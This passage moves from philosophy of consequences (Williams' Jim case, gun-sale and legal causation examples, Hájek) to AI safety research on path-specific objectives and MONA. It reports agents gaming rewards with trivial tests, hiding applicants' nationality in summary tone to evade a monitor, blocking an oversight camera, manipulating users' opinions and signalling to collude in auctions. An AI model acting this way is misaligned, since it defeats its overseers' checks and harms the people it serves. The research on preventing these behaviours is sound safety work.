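Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. He traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that if I refrain from an action knowing that things will turn out worse than if I had performed it, I am responsible for the worse outcome. Williams replies that Jim's refusal doesn't *make* Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". He also argues that people build their lives around certain commitments, and that it is absurd to expect them to set these aside whenever other people's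 plans change the utilitarian sum.

A consequentialist can answer that Jim would be sacrificing nineteen lives to keep his hands clean, and that this is self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams admits this is a powerful charge. But he thinks anyone who makes it assumes what they need to prove, because they treat Jim's horror as merely an unpleasant experience to be weighed against the villagers' lives. Jim may instead take his horror as a sign that shooting an innocent person is wrong.

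This is a fair reply, but it doesn't support leaving the nineteen out. Williams himself supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, though wrong about George, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone would think it enough for Jim to say that it was none of his business. If we ignored everything that depends on the captain and Pedro, shooting would cause one death and refusing none, so Jim should refuse even if the captain were holding twenty thousand people.

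Prior's problem also arises in Jim's case, because Jim has only the captain's word for what will follow. Suppose that if Jim shoots one person, there is a 0.9 chance that the captain frees the other nineteen and a 0.1 chance that he kills them anyway. If Jim refuses, there is a 0.8 chance that the captain has all twenty shot and a 0.2 chance that he is bluffing and kills nobody. Shooting then leads to 1 + (0.1 × 19), or 2.9, expected deaths, and refusing leads to 16. So the consequentialist can argue that Jim should shoot, without claiming to know what the captain would freely do.

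### Selling a gun to a murderer

Suppose a man walks into a shop, says that he is going to kill his neighbour, and asks for a gun. The shopkeeper sells him one, and the man kills his neighbour. All the harm depends on the man's free, deliberate and informed choice. If we leave out such effects, the only consequence of the sale that counts is the shopkeeper's profit, and selling the gun was the right thing to do.

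Leaving these effects out seems clearly wrong. If selling a gun raises the chance that the buyer will kill one person from 0.1 to 0.6, the sale increases the expected number of deaths by 0.5, and that is surely a reason not to sell it.

Lawyers can accept the intervening-act doctrine because they have other rules for people like the shopkeeper. A court could convict him of helping the murderer even if it didn't regard him as the cause of the death. A consequence-based objective has no comparable rules. It gives weight to helping a murderer only through the effects of that help, which this proposal leaves out.

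A defender of the doctrine might point out that counting the death doesn't always make the sale wrong either. If a rival next door would certainly have sold the same gun, refusing would have saved nobody. This is George's situation, and many people would still think it wrong to sell. But this is an argument for caring about other things besides consequences, and it doesn't justify leaving any consequences out.

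### Foreseeable acts and induced acts

The natural repair is to make exceptions. We might count another person's free act if it was foreseeable, or if the agent induced it.

The House of Lords once used a test of this kind, in a case that Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* summarises. A company kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, and an unknown person opened the tap and emptied the tank into a river. The court asked whether the stranger's act was normal or extraordinary, not whether it was free. It decided that the act was normal, so the company had still caused the pollution. In *Kennedy*, the House of Lords confined this test to the pollution statute in the diesel case. Otherwise, someone who prepared heroin for another man could be held to have caused him to inject it, because the injection is so foreseeable.

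The exception for induced acts has firmer support. In 1983 the Court of Appeal considered the case of Pagett, who had used a girl as a shield while shooting at police officers. They fired back and killed her. tutor2u's *R v Pagett (1983)* explains that a third party's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate, informed and independent of the accused's act. The officers were responding to Pagett, so he was still a cause of her death.

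Independence can be hard to judge. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman had thrown acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. He later asked Belgian doctors to end his life, which they lawfully did. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' act were free and voluntary, and so broke the chain of causation between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a jury should decide whether she had caused his death.

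Both exceptions bring back the questions we were trying to avoid. To decide whether a choice was foreseeable, we have to estimate how likely it was. To decide whether the agent induced it, we have to ask whether the other person would have made it anyway, which is a question about a counterfactual of freedom. The town's vote would probably fall under both exceptions, since the planners can predict it to some extent and the town will be responding to what the city does.

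A threshold for foreseeability also gives strange results. Suppose we count a murder only if it was more likely than not. A shopkeeper who sells guns to ten customers, each with a 0.4 chance of killing someone, can expect four deaths, but none of them counts. If he sells one gun to a customer with a 0.6 chance, the death counts in full. We could avoid this by counting every possible death in proportion to its probability, but then we would be calculating expected value.

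### Counting only the near future

Hájek also considers shortening the list by counting only consequences that are near in time and not too specific. It seems like common sense that if you help the old lady across the street, she will be significantly happier for the next few minutes, and that if you go to the pub, you will have fun for an hour or two. Adding which neurons would fire in your brain at the pub would be too specific, and adding that you would eventually have eleven great-grandchildren would be looking too far ahead.

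This helps with several of his earlier objections. A vague description of the action no longer has to determine an exact history of the world. Your clumsiness also matters less, because you could arrive at the pub at many different moments and still enjoy yourself.

Hájek nevertheless rejects the proposal. He thinks even these modest claims are false, because the old lady might take offence or have a heart attack, and you might get into a fight at the pub. He admits this goes against common sense, so he doesn't rely on it. His main objection is the doomsday coin. The destruction of the world would be immediate and unspecific, but there is no fact about whether it would follow.

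The same is true of Jim. The captain will decide within a minute whether to free the villagers, and nobody needs to know the exact path of a bullet. A short time limit removes many open choices from the calculation, but the ones that remain can be the most important. It also removes effects that plainly matter. The sale is no better if the customer tells the shopkeeper that he will wait ten years before killing his neighbour. If we use probabilities, as Hájek prefers, we don't need a time limit to make the comparison well defined.

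### Cutting one path out of the objective

Designers of AI systems sometimes have a good reason to leave out effects that pass through people's choices. A system that is rewarded when users click on the articles it recommends could earn more reward by gradually changing users' opinions until the users became easier to predict. Its designers may want it to have no reason to do this, even if they can't say which opinions people should hold.

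Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something like a user's opinion a "delicate" state. It is hard to write a reward for it, and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. They analyse the problem with causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use to work out what an agent has an incentive to observe or control. A simple diagram for the recommender has four variables and two paths:

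- Article shown → user's loyalty to the site → clicks
- Article shown → user's opinion → clicks

The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Here it can have an incentive to control both the user's loyalty and the user's opinion. If we remove the arrow from the article to the opinion, only the incentive to win loyalty remains.

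The designers can't stop articles from affecting people's opinions, so they leave that effect out of the calculation. They choose a default action, estimate what the user's opinion would be if the system took it, and use that opinion when they score every other action. The article still affects the score through loyalty, but changing the user's opinion doesn't raise the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. If the calculation fixes the person's position as "on the path", pushing gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent notices and takes the short way.

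Designers can set the default by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, using a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or leaving the state as it is now. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, averaging over 100 runs. Each method slowed the change in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

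But preferences still changed, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect. The method removes the incentive to influence people but gives the system no reason to avoid influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The gun sale fails this requirement. If designers fixed the customer's behaviour at "kills nobody", an automated shop would have no incentive to encourage murder, but it would also have no reason to refuse the sale.

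The choice of default can also decide the result. Suppose we treat the town's vote as delicate. If we fix it at Share, Build beats Wait by 10 to 6. If we fix it at Refuse, Wait beats Build by 4 to 2. We could instead fix it at whatever the town would do if the city waited. If w is the chance that the town would then share, Build scores 2 + 8w and Wait scores 4 + 2w, so Build is better if w is greater than one third. The planners would still need to predict how the town would respond to waiting, though no longer how it would respond to a reservoir.

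Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects within a single step, experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions. We would need to see a person respond to one article while their opinions developed as though they had seen a different one. Simulated users allow this because the programmer decides how they work.

### Leaving the future to an overseer

A more recent design, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), shortens the period over which the agent optimises. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose it to address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. They are especially worried about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

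In place of the later rewards that a reinforcement learning agent normally pursues, MONA uses an overseer's judgement. If the agent takes action a in state s, it tries to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that will pay off later, unless the overseer can already see why the first step is useful.

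In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could easily pass. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

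In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality, and the average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 under both training methods. But the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in its tone, making identical finances sound healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no real difference to its decisions.

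The remaining experiment used a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent didn't block the camera. The researchers could still get good behaviour when they added errors to the overseer's judgement, though with larger errors the agent had to plan further ahead for itself.

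These results show that a shorter horizon can remove an incentive for deception even if the overseer never detects the deception. But the environments were simple, and the language models took only two steps in each task. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, and it may miss good strategies that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend using it on 2025 systems.

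MONA still requires someone to predict what other people will do, but that task falls to the overseer. Suppose an AI planner recommends the reservoir. The immediate reward is the building cost, −3. What follows is worth 13 if the town shares and 5 if it refuses, which gives the usual totals of 10 and 2. An overseer who thinks the two responses equally likely gives an approval of 9, so Build scores 6. This is the same expected value as before, but calculated with the overseer's credence instead of the planner's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval equals the true expected value of what would follow under such a policy, so the hard part is getting the approval right.

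Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real outcome. In the loan task, they tried replacing the overseer's guess with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality began to affect decisions again. Basing approval on the overseer's opinion fits well with Prior's view of open choices, since an overseer can form an opinion about the town before there is any fact about how it will vote. But the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer in a single step, for example by exaggerating how friendly the town is.

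Farquhar and colleagues also tried to test MONA on two agents learning at the same time. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. During ordinary training, the agents experimented with signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 when they could afford to pay a lot and 0.01 when they couldn't. But they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, just as the MONA agents did, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.
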